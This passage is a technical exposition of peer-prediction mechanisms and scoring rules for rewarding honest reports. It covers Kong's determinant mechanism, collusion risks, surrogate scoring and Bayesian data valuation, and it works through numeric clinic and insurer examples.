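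The same paper shows that several earlier schemes fit this principle, including those of Miller and colleagues and of Dasgupta and Ghosh, and Prelec's 2004 Bayesian Truth Serum. The Bayesian Truth Serum asks people for their own answer and a forecast of how others will answer, so the payer doesn't need to know a prior. But its guarantee requires the number of respondents to grow without limit, which Dasgupta and Ghosh consider infeasible when each extra report costs money.

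Designing a scheme then means finding a suitable measure and estimating it. Neither mutual information nor the absolute values of Δ can be estimated without bias from a fixed number of tasks, so schemes based on either are exactly truthful only in the limit of unlimited data. Kong's determinant mutual information (DMI) is the absolute determinant of the joint table of two parties' reports. Its square is a polynomial in the table's entries, so the square can be estimated without bias from a fixed number of tasks.

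### The determinant mechanism

Kong's scheme works as follows, for questions with C possible answers:

1. Give both people the same questions, at least 2C of them, each person in a separate random order. They may not communicate.
2. Split the questions into two parts with at least C questions each.
3. For each part, make a table with C rows and C columns that counts how often each pair of answers occurs.
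4. Multiply the determinants of the two tables, and pay each person in proportion to the product. With more than two people, add up the products over each person's peers.

Kong illustrates this with 11 yes-or-no questions, where the two determinants are −6 and −4. These tables would give that result:

| | Part 1, Bob: yes | Part 1, Bob: no | Part 2, Bob: yes | Part 2, Bob: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
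| Alice: yes | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Alice: no | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The first determinant is 1 × 0 − 2 × 3 = −6, the second is 1 × 0 − 2 × 2 = −4, and the payment is −6 × −4 = 24. Alice and Bob disagree on nine of the 11 questions and still earn a positive amount, because the disagreement is consistent across both parts. If Alice reversed all her answers, she would agree with Bob on those nine questions, the determinants would be 6 and 4, and she would again get 24. Someone whose tastes are the opposite of their peer's therefore has no reason to hide them. The payment is negative if the two people's answers are positively correlated in one part and negatively correlated in the other.

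The proof that honest reporting earns the highest expected payment has three steps. First, the expected determinant of each count table is a fixed multiple of the determinant of the underlying joint table. A determinant adds and subtracts products of C entries from different rows and columns. Each question contributes to only one entry, so each product counts ordered lists of C different questions. Answers to different questions are independent, so the expected value of each product is the product of the corresponding probabilities, times the number of ways to choose C questions in order.

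Second, the two parts have no questions in common, so the expected payment is the product of the two expected determinants. It is therefore a constant times the squared determinant of the joint table.

Third, let U be the joint table of the honest answers. Let F be Alice's strategy, where F(k, i) is the probability that she reports k when her honest answer is i, and let G be the same for Bob. The joint table of the reports is FUGᵀ. By the product rule, Alice's expected payment is

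constant × det(F)² × det(U)² × det(G)².

As with a garbling of the clinic's report, |det(F)| is at most one and equals one only when F is a relabelling. Reporting honestly therefore maximises Alice's expected payment whatever Bob does.

### Dominant and informed truthfulness

This property, called dominant truthfulness, requires honesty to be a best choice whatever strategies the others use, and strictly better than any strategy except a relabelling if a suitable peer is honest. For DMI, a peer is suitable if det(U) is not zero for that peer.

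Informed truthfulness requires that honesty by everyone be an equilibrium that pays each person at least as much as any other combination of strategies, and strictly more than any combination in which the reports carry no information. DMI has this property too, because det(F)² × det(G)² is at most one and uninformative reports make the determinant zero.

Neither property implies the other. Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme is informed-truthful but not dominantly truthful, because an honest clinic loses money if its peer swaps the labels. Conversely, suppose the insurer pays by DMI and gives each clinic a large bonus for every "sick" in the other clinic's report. A clinic cannot affect its own bonus, so honesty is still dominant, but both clinics would earn more by agreeing to call everyone sick.

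Even with both properties, uninformative reporting can be stable. If clinic B calls everyone sick, det(G) is zero and clinic A's expected payment is zero whatever it reports, so an honest report is no better than any other. If examining patients costs money, A will not examine them, and then B has no reason to either. Kong therefore notes that the scheme can motivate effort only if each person believes that enough others are making an effort.

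The schemes differ in how much the payer must know and how many questions each person must answer:

| Scheme | What the payer must know | Questions per person |
|---|---|---|
| Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser | The joint table of honest answers | 1 |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh | Two possible answers, positively correlated | 2 |
| Correlated Agreement | Which answers are positively correlated | 2 |
| Correlated Agreement, learned | Nothing | Unlimited for an exact guarantee |
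| DMI | Nothing | 2C |

### Ranking reporters against an unseen truth

A payment that rewards honesty may still rank imperfect reporters incorrectly. Kong proves that DMI payments rank them correctly in expectation if at least three reporters are informative and the reports are conditionally independent given the true answer. Kong defines a reporter's quality as the squared determinant of the joint table of their reports and the truth. Of any two reporters, the one with the higher quality has the higher expected payment, even though nobody can compute the quality without knowing the truth.

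Take three clinics that diagnose the same patients, half of them sick, with accuracies of 95%, 90% and 70%:

| Clinic's accuracy | Quality against the truth | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0506 | 0.0405 |
| 90% | 0.0400 | 0.0388 |
| 70% | 0.0100 | 0.0145 |

Each clinic's payment here is the sum of its squared DMI with each of the other two. The payments to the two best clinics both include the squared DMI between them, which cancels when one payment is subtracted from the other. This leaves each clinic's squared DMI with the third clinic. By the product rule, that term is the clinic's own quality times a factor, here 0.16, that depends only on the third clinic's accuracy. The difference in payment is therefore 0.16 times the difference in quality. With only two clinics, the payments would always be equal, which is why the theorem needs a third.

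The factor is different for each pair of clinics, so the payments rank the clinics correctly but don't show how much they differ in quality. The two best clinics differ clearly in quality but barely in payment, because only the weakest clinic separates them. Kong's general error bound would require about 12 billion patients to rank these two correctly with 95% confidence, but a direct approximation suggests about 1,000 are enough.

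This theorem contains the main idea of reliability scoring. The third clinic plays the same role as the blood test. The payer doesn't know the third clinic's error rates, but those rates multiply both of the other clinics' scores by the same number. Kong's quality measure is the Gram determinant score that a report would get if the scorer saw the true data. Chen and colleagues replace the third clinic with any related observation, and because they use the Gram matrix, the table doesn't have to be square as it does in DMI.

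### Reporting on all tasks at once

Kong's proof assumes that people apply the same rule to every question. Frongillo showed that a clinic gains nothing by instead planning its whole report at once if the other clinics treat each patient separately, so it is still an equilibrium for every clinic to report honestly.

But both stronger properties fail when the other clinics may also plan across patients. Frongillo's example has two people, four questions and the split {1, 2}, {3, 4}. On each question, both people see the same answer, which is "high" or "low" with equal probability. If both report honestly, each part's determinant is one when its two answers differ, which happens half the time, and zero otherwise, so the expected payment is 1/4. If both ignore what they see and report high, low, high, low, both determinants and the payment are always one.

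This breaks informed truthfulness, because two people earn four times as much from uninformative reports as from honest ones. It also breaks dominant truthfulness, because against someone who always reports high, low, high, low, an honest person earns zero on average, while a person who copies the pattern earns one.

The two people can use the pattern only if they put the questions in the same order. If each sees the questions in a separate random order and cannot tell them apart, the patterns line up only by chance and the expected payment is zero. But clinics can tell their patients apart and could order them alphabetically. Planning a pattern does not help a clinic if the insurer compares its reports with a blood test, because no one can make the test results follow a pattern.

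### Answer scales of different sizes

Two reporters may also use different scales. Suppose one clinic grades each patient's illness from one to five, while the other reports only "sick" or "healthy". Kong's 2026 result about observations with too few possible values then applies to the clinic with five grades. If a scheme has a finite number of tasks, uninformative reports earn zero on average, and garbling never raises the expected payment, then that clinic's expected payment is zero. No such scheme can give both clinics a useful incentive.

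The payer can still reward the clinic that gives one of two answers, because the other clinic's five grades are detailed enough to compare against. The payer could also merge the five grades into two before scoring, but then the clinic reporting them would have no reason to distinguish between merged grades.

A third option is to pay both clinics by Kong's sum of squared differences, which works for scales of any size but can reward merging grades. It protects against relabelling and ignoring the truth whatever rule the other clinic uses, as long as that clinic applies the rule to each patient separately.

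### Knowing more than the scale allows

Even with equal scales, people usually know more than they can report. A doctor who may say only "sick" or "healthy" also knows which cases were close. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) studies reporters who see a number but must give one of two answers. It finds that schemes that are truthful when reporters see only one of two values are generally no longer truthful in this setting.

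For example, suppose the guidelines tell both clinics to count borderline patients as sick, and each clinic calls 60% of all patients sick. Of the patients clinic A finds borderline, clinic B calls only 55% sick. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme, reporting a patient as sick pays only if B is more likely than usual to say "sick". Since 55% is below 60%, A gains by calling its borderline patients healthy. The same change also raises A's expected DMI payment. If 30% of all patients are borderline and B calls 98% of the patients A finds clearly sick "sick", that payment rises by about a third.

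DMI's proof doesn't cover this lie, because the lie depends on something besides the official diagnosis. A clinic facing a blood test has the same opportunity if borderline patients test positive less often than patients in general. The payer can avoid the problem by choosing a cut-off between the two answers that an honest clinic has no reason to move. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* works out when a cut-off has this property for several schemes, but finding one requires knowing how the two clinics' assessments are related.

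### Collusion and shared errors

All these schemes reward related reports, and they assume that only the truth relates them. If two clinics can talk to each other, they can invent a list of diagnoses and both submit it. If they mark half the patients as sick, their reports have a squared DMI of 0.0625, compared with 0.0256 for honest reports from two clinics that are each 90% accurate.

Even without talking, both could call a patient sick if the patient was born on an even-numbered day. This earns as much as the invented list, takes no effort and is unrelated to health. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme it would pay about $0.50 per patient instead of $0.32. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) models this situation with two signals, a useful one that takes effort and a worthless one that takes none and is identical for everyone. For Correlated Agreement, *Informed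 Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* shows that nobody gains from such a switch if the intended signal has a higher expected payment than any other signal could earn. But when there are two possible answers, an effortless signal that is identical for everyone and splits the tasks evenly earns the highest possible payment, so no imperfect diagnosis can meet this condition.

Proponents and critics of these schemes disagree about the remedy. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* argues that peer prediction makes things worse, and proposes checking some reports against the truth. Dasgupta and Ghosh consider random checks too wasteful at the scale needed to motivate effort, so they instead keep people from knowing who their peers are. This can stop a private agreement between two clinics, but not a habit that all clinics share, such as reading the first line of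 the file and skipping the examination. Where such a shared habit is a real risk, an insurer that can have some patients examined independently has good reason to pay for it.

With many reporters, a pact between only some of them is less profitable. *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (2025) considers 40 colluders among 100 people under a scheme like that of Miller and colleagues. Someone who has seen "low" expects 0.52 if everyone is honest, but only 0.20 from each honest peer after reporting "high". If the 40 agree always to report "high", the same scoring rule gives each of them 0.92 from every other member of the group. Averaged over all 99 peers, members who have seen "high" then earn 0.77 instead of 0.68, while those who have seen "low" earn 0.48 instead of 0.52. Two thirds of people see "high", so members gain on average if they join before looking. After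 looking, those who have seen "low" would rather that everyone were honest.

Errors can also coincide without any dishonesty, and this undermines Kong's ranking theorem. Suppose one clinic is 95% accurate and makes its errors independently. Two others are each 80% accurate, but their doctors trained together and always reach the same diagnosis. Each of these two earns 0.081, mostly for agreeing with the other, while the best clinic earns 0.036. The payer would therefore rank the best clinic last, and a larger dataset would make the payer more confident in that ranking.

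Replacing people with instruments does not remove the problem if one source can influence them all. *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (2026) studies sensors that estimate the carbon content of soil, where a change in moisture can shift every reading at once. It proves that a payer can detect and deter such manipulation from the reports alone exactly when the sensors are diverse. Otherwise the altered soil looks the same as soil that really has more carbon. (For deterrence, the proof considers only payment rules under which an honest source never earns less for having more carbon.)

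The paper tests this on 37,280 European soil spectra with eight models that estimate carbon. Under a simulated change in moisture, methods that ignored the possibility of manipulation overstated the credit due by up to 57%. A method that estimated the carbon and the manipulation together stayed nearly unbiased and was about seven times less sensitive to the change, but it was less accurate when the source was honest and had only modest power to detect manipulation. The test did not include real samples measured both wet and dry.

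## Scoring when more is known: proper scoring rules and model-based payments

Sometimes a scorer knows more than a detail-free method requires. A laboratory may have published how often its blood test is positive for sick and for healthy people, or the insurer may have paid for a few thorough examinations to estimate those rates. The insurer can then pay for each diagnosis separately, count false labels and penalise swapped ones.

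### Two proper scoring rules

Suppose a forecaster states a probability p that a test will be positive, and let y be 1 if it is and 0 if it is not. The quadratic rule, or Brier score, pays 1 − (p − y)². The logarithmic rule pays the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual result, which is ln p for a positive test and ln(1 − p) for a negative one.

To see that the quadratic rule is proper, let q be the forecaster's honest belief. The expected payment is

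q(1 − (1 − p)²) + (1 − q)(1 − p²) = 1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)².

Only the last term depends on the stated p, and it is zero when p equals q. The honest forecast therefore has the highest expected payment, and any other forecast reduces it by the squared distance between p and q. Under the logarithmic rule, the reduction is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)), which is zero for the honest forecast and positive for every other. Quadratic payments stay between 0 and 1, but logarithmic payments have no lower limit, since a forecaster who rules out a result that then occurs gets minus infinity.

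### Paying for each label when the experiment is known

If the insurer knows P, it can read each diagnosis as a forecast. "Sick" means an 80% chance of a positive test, and "healthy" means a 10% chance. Under the logarithmic rule it pays ln P(y | reported label) for each patient. The expected payments per patient are:

| True state | Logarithmic: truth | Logarithmic: lie | Quadratic: truth | Quadratic: lie |
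|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick | −0.50 | −1.86 | 0.84 | 0.35 |
| Healthy | −0.33 | −1.47 | 0.91 | 0.42 |

The clinic does best by reporting truthfully on each patient separately, so the scheme works even for a dataset with one record. A clinic that swaps all its labels loses money on every patient. The scheme still fails if the clinic has seen the test results, because the quadratic rule then pays 0.96 for calling a patient who tested positive sick and 0.19 for calling the same patient healthy, whatever the patient's true state.

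Each false label, in either direction, lowers the quadratic payment by 0.49 points, the squared difference between the positive rates, so the total falls in proportion to the number of false labels. If a clinic gains $10 from each false case, paying slightly more than $20.41 per point removes the gain, regardless of how many of its patients are sick or how many labels are already false.

Under the quadratic rule, an unsure doctor does better to report the likelier diagnosis, but under the logarithmic rule, reporting "sick" pays more once the probability of sickness reaches about 46%. This is because the logarithmic rule penalizes calling a sick patient healthy more than calling a healthy patient sick.

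The insurer doesn't need to know the test's exact rates. With quadratic payments, the clinic does better to report "sick" when the patient's chance of testing positive is above the midpoint of the two assumed rates, here 45%. Truthful reporting therefore remains best as long as the real rate of positive tests is above 45% for sick patients and below it for healthy ones. If the test actually detects only 40% of the sick, the clinic's best strategy is to report every patient as healthy.

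A few verified records are enough to set the midpoint. Suppose the insurer thoroughly examines ten sick and ten healthy patients and uses the observed rate of positive blood tests in each group. If the true rates are 80% and 10%, truth is the best report more than 99.9% of the time. A weaker test would need more verified patients.

### Why fixed payments fail when the experiment is unknown

A score is additive if it gives a fixed number of points to each pair of report and observation and sums the points over the records. The payments above are additive, and so is the number of matches between diagnoses and tests.

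Let g(y) be the points that the clinic gains by reporting "sick" instead of "healthy" when the result is y. Truthful reporting is best only if the average of g is positive over a sick patient's possible results and negative over a healthy patient's. Under a second test that is positive for 10% of the sick and 80% of the healthy, sick patients test positive as often as healthy patients did under the first test, and vice versa. The average of g is then negative for sick patients and positive for healthy ones, so the clinic earns more points by misreporting both. With the quadratic payments above, the padded report's 100 false cases lose 49 points under the first test and gain 49 under the second.

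The argument works for any number of labels, since an experiment can always swap two labels' observations. The only additive scores that never favour a lie are those in which the report makes no difference. Favouring a lie is worse than the tie between truth and relabelling that no detail-free score can avoid. Γ penalises padding under both tests, while an additive score rewards it under one.

The determinant avoids the problem because the value of each pair depends on the other records. For two labels, the score is proportional to (ad − bc)², where a, b, c and d are again the four counts of reports and test results. One more positive test among the reported sick adds 1 to a and therefore d to ad − bc. This raises the score if the reported sick test positive more often than the reported healthy, and usually lowers it if they test positive less often.

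Aznag and colleagues prove that an unbiased estimate of any nonzero dependence measure requires at least four records, so comparing records two or three at a time doesn't help.

### Surrogate scoring rules

A surrogate scoring rule uses known error rates to score a report as if the scorer had seen the truth. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, start with any score S(r, x) that compares a report r with a true value x of 0 or 1. The scorer sees only a noisy signal y. Let e₁ be the probability that a true 1 appears as 0, and e₀ the probability that a true 0 appears as 1. The corrected scores for the two signals are

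φ(r, 1) = [(1 − e₀) S(r, 1) − e₁ S(r, 0)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

φ(r, 0) = [(1 − e₁) S(r, 0) − e₀ S(r, 1)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁).

If the truth is 1, the signal is 1 with probability 1 − e₁ and 0 with probability e₁. Averaging the two scores with these weights cancels the S(r, 0) terms and leaves S(r, 1). Likewise, if the truth is 0, the average is S(r, 0).

For the clinic, let 1 stand for sick and for a positive test, so e₁ is 0.2 and e₀ is 0.1. If S gives one point for a correct label and none for a false one, the corrected points are:

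| | Test positive | Test negative |
|---|---|---|
| Reported sick | 1.286 | −0.143 |
| Reported healthy | −0.286 | 1.143 |

A sick patient whom the clinic reports as sick scores 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1 point on average. A healthy patient whom it reports as sick scores 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0. The average score therefore estimates the share of correct labels. For the earlier sample of 1,000 patients from the padded clinic, the average is 0.884, which suggests 116 false labels, compared with the true number of 100.

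Knowing P thus removes the obstacle that Chen and colleagues used to prove that no detail-free score can preserve the Hamming ordering. With more than two labels, the scorer can find suitable points whenever the columns of P are linearly independent. It can also weight each kind of mistake differently, so an insurer can count a false diagnosis as worse than a missed one.

The disadvantage is noise, which grows as 1 − e₀ − e₁ approaches zero. With 1,000 patients and the usual test, the estimated share of correct labels has a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points. If the test were positive for 50% of the sick and 40% of the healthy, the points for a single patient would range from −5 to 6, and the standard deviation would rise to about 16 percentage points. Assuming the wrong error rates also biases the result. If the usual test detected only 70% of the sick while the insurer assumed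 80%, an honest balanced clinic would seem to have about 71 false labels.

The correction also works when doctors state probabilities. A doctor who thinks a patient is 70% likely to be sick expects a positive test with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 59%. If the insurer applied the Brier score directly to the blood test, the doctor would do best to say 59%, but with the corrected score the doctor does best to say 70%. *Replication Markets* (2020), which describes a project for forecasting whether research findings replicate, uses surrogate scores to give better forecasters more weight when it combines their predictions.

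### Learning the error rates from agreement

Liu and Chen also show how to learn the error rates from people's reports when nobody has verified any of them. Suppose 30% of patients are sick, and three doctors independently call 80% of the sick and 10% of the healthy "sick". One doctor says "sick" with probability c₁ = 0.31, two doctors both say it with probability c₂ = 0.199, and all three say it with probability c₃ = 0.1543. These figures determine the sum and the product of the two unknown rates:

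sum = (c₃ − c₁c₂) / (c₂ − c₁²) = 0.9

product = (c₁c₃ − c₂²) / (c₂ − c₁²) = 0.08.

The rates must be 80% and 10%, but the figures don't determine which rate applies to sick patients. Either 30% of patients are sick and the doctors are usually right, or 70% are sick and the doctors are usually wrong. Liu and Chen therefore also require knowing which of the two true labels is more common. Their scheme then pays each person a surrogate score against another person's report. With enough people and questions, telling the truth is each person's best strategy whatever the others do, provided that everyone treats all questions alike and the others' reports carry some information.

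They tested the scheme on seven sets of human answers to yes-or-no questions about American state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. In five of the sets, the estimated error rates were within eight percentage points of the real ones. For general knowledge and skin lesions, the estimates were 14 to 16 points too low, probably because people shared the same misconceptions, so their agreement looked like accuracy. In a forecasting competition with over 1,000 participants and 100 geopolitical events, the scores closely followed the Brier scores that participants earned once the outcomes were known.

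*Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes an alternative, proxy scoring rules, which score each forecast against an unbiased estimate of the true probability instead of correcting for a biased signal. One candidate for this estimate is the group's mean forecast, moved closer to 0 or 1.

### Buying datasets with a Bayesian model

A buyer may want whole datasets that help to estimate an unknown quantity, such as how often a drug works. Chen, Shen and Zheng study this problem in *Truthful Data Acquisition via Peer Prediction*. Several providers hold data, and the buyer has none of its own to check them against. Let θ be the unknown quantity, D one provider's dataset and E everyone else's data. The buyer computes

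ratio = Σ p(θ | D) × p(θ | E) / p(θ),

where the sum runs over all possible values of θ, and bases the provider's payment on the ratio's logarithm, the pointwise mutual information.

If the datasets are independent once θ is known, the ratio equals p(E | D)/p(E), and the payment is ln p(E | D) − ln p(E). The first term is the logarithmic scoring rule applied to the forecast of the others' data implied by the provider's own data. The provider cannot influence the second term.

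For example, suppose a drug helps either 80% or 20% of patients, and both are equally likely at first. Hospitals A and B have each treated one patient, and A's patient recovered. Hospital A now gives the higher rate a probability of 80%, so it expects B's patient to have recovered with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. If B is honest, A's payments are:

| A's report | B's patient recovered | B's patient did not | A's expected payment |
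|---|---|---|---|
| One recovery (true) | 0.307 | −0.446 | 0.066 |
| One failure | −0.446 | 0.307 | −0.205 |
| Two recoveries (a duplicate) | 0.425 | −0.754 | 0.048 |

Duplicating the record makes A's implied forecast too confident, and the logarithmic rule penalises that.

The buyer must know the prior p(θ) and how to update it from each dataset, but it doesn't always need a full model of the data. In a regression, it can ignore how the input variables are distributed if that distribution is unrelated to θ. With this knowledge, the buyer can make honest reporting by everyone an equilibrium. A provider who submits a false dataset that would change the buyer's beliefs about θ earns strictly less than by reporting honestly, if the other providers have enough data. When θ has m possible values that all produce different data, m − 1 records from other providers are enough. Providers earn the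 same as they would for the truth if their false data leaves the buyer's beliefs unchanged.

To stay within a budget and avoid negative payments, the buyer rescales the logarithms using their lowest and highest possible values. For the mean of normally distributed data with known variance, the payment changes with the reported values, including false ones, and has no lower limit, so the buyer must restrict the values that providers may report before rescaling. The paper says that both limits exist and that the payment depends only on the number of records, but its formula omits an exponential factor that depends on the reported values. Suppose the mean has a standard normal prior, the measurement noise has variance 1, and two providers have one measurement each. The paper's formula gives a ratio of 1.15 whatever they report, but the correct ratio is 1.36 if both report 1, and 0.70 if one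 reports 1 and the other −1.

Payments that are never negative also attract people with no data. Chen, Shen and Zheng warn that someone can be paid for invented data, and can earn more by opening several accounts. They also leave open whether more accurate datasets earn more on average.

### Scoring against hidden test data

A buyer with test data of its own can score a single source. Chen, Qi and colleagues use the same logarithm, with the test data T in place of the other providers' data, and replace the sum over θ with a simpler formula:

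score = ln [ p(η | D) × p(η | T) / (p(η) × p(η | D, T)) ].

Here η can be any single value of θ, and the choice does not change the ratio. For example, suppose hospital B's record is the test data and both patients recovered. The combined data then give the 80% rate a probability of 16/17. With η = 80%, the ratio is 0.8 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 16/17) = 1.36. With η = 20%, it is 0.2 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 1/17) = 1.36. The buyer only has to fit the model three times, to D, to T and to both together. Any false dataset costs the source the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the forecasts of T implied by the true and the false data.

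In a test on pairs of image datasets with known mutual information, the score's estimates had a rank correlation of about 0.97 with the true values. The best rival method reached between 0.63 and 0.77. Chen, Qi and colleagues then changed training data in two ways. They removed mislabelled pictures, which should make the data more informative, or they removed pictures so that an irrelevant feature, such as the background colour, matched the test set:

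| Pictures | Score: mislabelled removed | Score: matched to test set | Accuracy: mislabelled removed | Accuracy: matched to test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | +13.6 | −14.0 | +0.3 points | +0.5 points |
| Planes and cars | +1.5 | −4.7 | +7.3 points | +0.8 points |
| Cats and dogs | +21.0 | −2.8 | +2.7 points | +1.0 points |

Test accuracy rose in every case, so a buyer who paid for accuracy would reward both changes, but the score rewarded only the first.

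Another test compared three ways of choosing 5,000 examples for training a language model to judge answers. A repetitive selection received the lowest score. It gave the highest accuracy on similar data but the lowest on human judgements from Reddit. This is weaker evidence, because the accuracies differed by less than half a percentage point. The score fails when datasets are too small to train a useful model, or so large that the samples overlap heavily. Its value depends strongly on the prior, although the rankings it produced in the tests did not.

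An insurer with prior beliefs about its blood test can apply the same principle to the clinic's labels. It pays the logarithm of the probability that its model assigns to all the test results, given the reported labels. Suppose the insurer considers every positive rate equally likely, independently for the sick and the healthy. If the tests come out exactly as expected, the balanced clinic scores about −419 for an honest report and −511 for the padded one. If the clinic shares the insurer's prior, an honest report has the highest expected score at any dataset size, but swapping all the labels gives the same score because this prior treats both labels alike. A clinic that knows the test better than the insurer may be able to raise its expected score by lying when the dataset is small.

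### Sharing rewards among several sources

Scoring each source separately can overpay for redundant data. Suppose hospitals A and B have nearly the same data, worth 6 points whether a buyer gets one dataset or both. Hospital C has different data that always add 6 points. Scored separately, each hospital gets 6 points, for a total of 18, but the combined data are worth only 12.

*Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (Sim, Fan and colleagues, 2026) solves this with the Shapley value, which pays each source the average amount it adds over all orders in which the sources could join. Hospitals A and B then get 3 points each and C gets 6. The value of a group's data is again its pointwise mutual information with a hidden test set. A source's report affects only the value of groups that include that source. Reporting truthfully maximises the expected value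 of each of those groups, so it also maximises the source's expected Shapley value.

The proof requires all sources to accept the same model and prior, the test data to follow that model, and each source to believe the others are honest. If there is no test set, the buyer can set aside part of each source's data and score each source on the parts set aside from the others. If a source were also scored on its own part, it could raise its reward by submitting data that predict each other well.

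In the main experiments, one of three sources could tell the truth, withhold half its data, add noise to the outputs or the inputs, submit its data three times, or add invented records. Telling the truth earned the most on average on simulated data, heart disease records and power plant data. But when the researchers added enough noise to the test data, withholding data or adding noise to them could earn more. Both made the model's forecasts less certain, which suited test data that were noisier than the model assumed. A cap on rewards also weakened the incentive to tell the truth, because tripled data could reach the cap as easily as honest data.

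### Turning a scoring rule into a detail-free score

A proper scoring rule can be useful even when the scorer knows nothing about P. Aznag and colleagues measure how much a report improves a forecast of the observation. For a scoring rule R,

value of information = average of R(forecast given the report, observation) − average of R(forecast without the report, observation).

This is zero when reports and observations are independent. Garbling the reports never raises it, because a garbled report cannot lead to better forecasts than the original. The logarithmic rule gives Shannon mutual information. The quadratic rule gives the probability that two records with the same reported label have the same observation, minus the probability that any two records do. With two possible results, this is the version of the rule that sums the squared errors for both. The difference is 0.75 − 0.505 = 0.245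 for the honest balanced clinic and 0.163 for the padded report.

The quadratic version cannot be estimated without bias from any fixed number of records, because it is not a polynomial. Calculating the probability of a match within a reported group requires dividing by the group's frequency. Aznag and colleagues prove that every measure built from a scoring rule has this problem, unless the measure is always zero.

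A random number of records solves it, because waiting for a label to recur does the work of the division:

1. Draw a record and note its label and observation.
2. Keep drawing until the same label appears again.
3. Score one point if these two records have the same observation, and subtract one point if the first two records drawn do.

If a label has frequency r, the wait lasts 1/r draws on average. Averaged over the first record's label, the wait is n draws when there are n labels, so the method uses n + 1 records on average. A faster version needs only three records on average, but its payment grows with the length of the wait. A person who answers questions one at a time could then raise the payment by avoiding the first label in later answers, but a clinic that submits its whole report in advance cannot.

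For a complete report, a variant that is not in the paper is even simpler. The insurer picks a random patient, then a random second patient with the same reported label, and pays if their test results match. It pays nothing if the label appears only once. The probability that two patients with different true labels match is at most the average of the match probabilities for two patients with the first label and two with the second. Every patient in a group of two or more is as likely to be picked first as second, so grouping patients with different true labels can't raise the expected payment above the honest level. If every true label occurs at least twice and no two labels have the same pattern of observations, the truthful report has a higher expected payment than any other report except a relabelling.

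This works even when Γ is always zero. In the earlier example, a two-result test is positive for 10%, 50% and 90% of patients at three disease stages. If the stages are equally common, honest reporting produces a match about 71% of the time, and merging the first two stages lowers this to 66%. But with three or more labels, the ranking of imperfect reports depends on the test, because a clinic loses little by confusing two stages that the test barely separates.

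All the methods below can fail if a source sees the observations, or the data the scorer compares its report with, before reporting.

| What the scorer knows | Method | Guarantee | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The experiment P | Proper scoring rule applied to P(y given the reported label) | Truth is best for each record, and a swap loses money | A wrong P can reward lies |
| The observation's error rates, perhaps from verified records | Surrogate scoring rule | The average score equals the score against the truth, so it can count errors | Very noisy if the observation is weak |
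| Three independent reports per record, and which of two labels is more common | Surrogate scoring with learned error rates | Truth is best in large datasets | Shared mistakes look like accuracy |
| A Bayesian model, and data from other providers | Pointwise mutual information | Truth is an equilibrium | A wrong model, and payments for invented data |
| A Bayesian model, and hidden test data | Pointwise mutual information, with Shapley values for several sources | Truth has the highest expected score if the model is right | Noisier test data than the model assumes can reward lies |
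| Only that each label has its own pattern of observations | Quadratic value of information | Truth beats everything except a relabelling | With three or more labels, the ranking of imperfect reports depends on the experiment |
| Only that the columns of P are linearly independent | Gram determinant score | Truth beats everything except a relabelling, and the ranking is the same for every such experiment | Cannot count errors in general |
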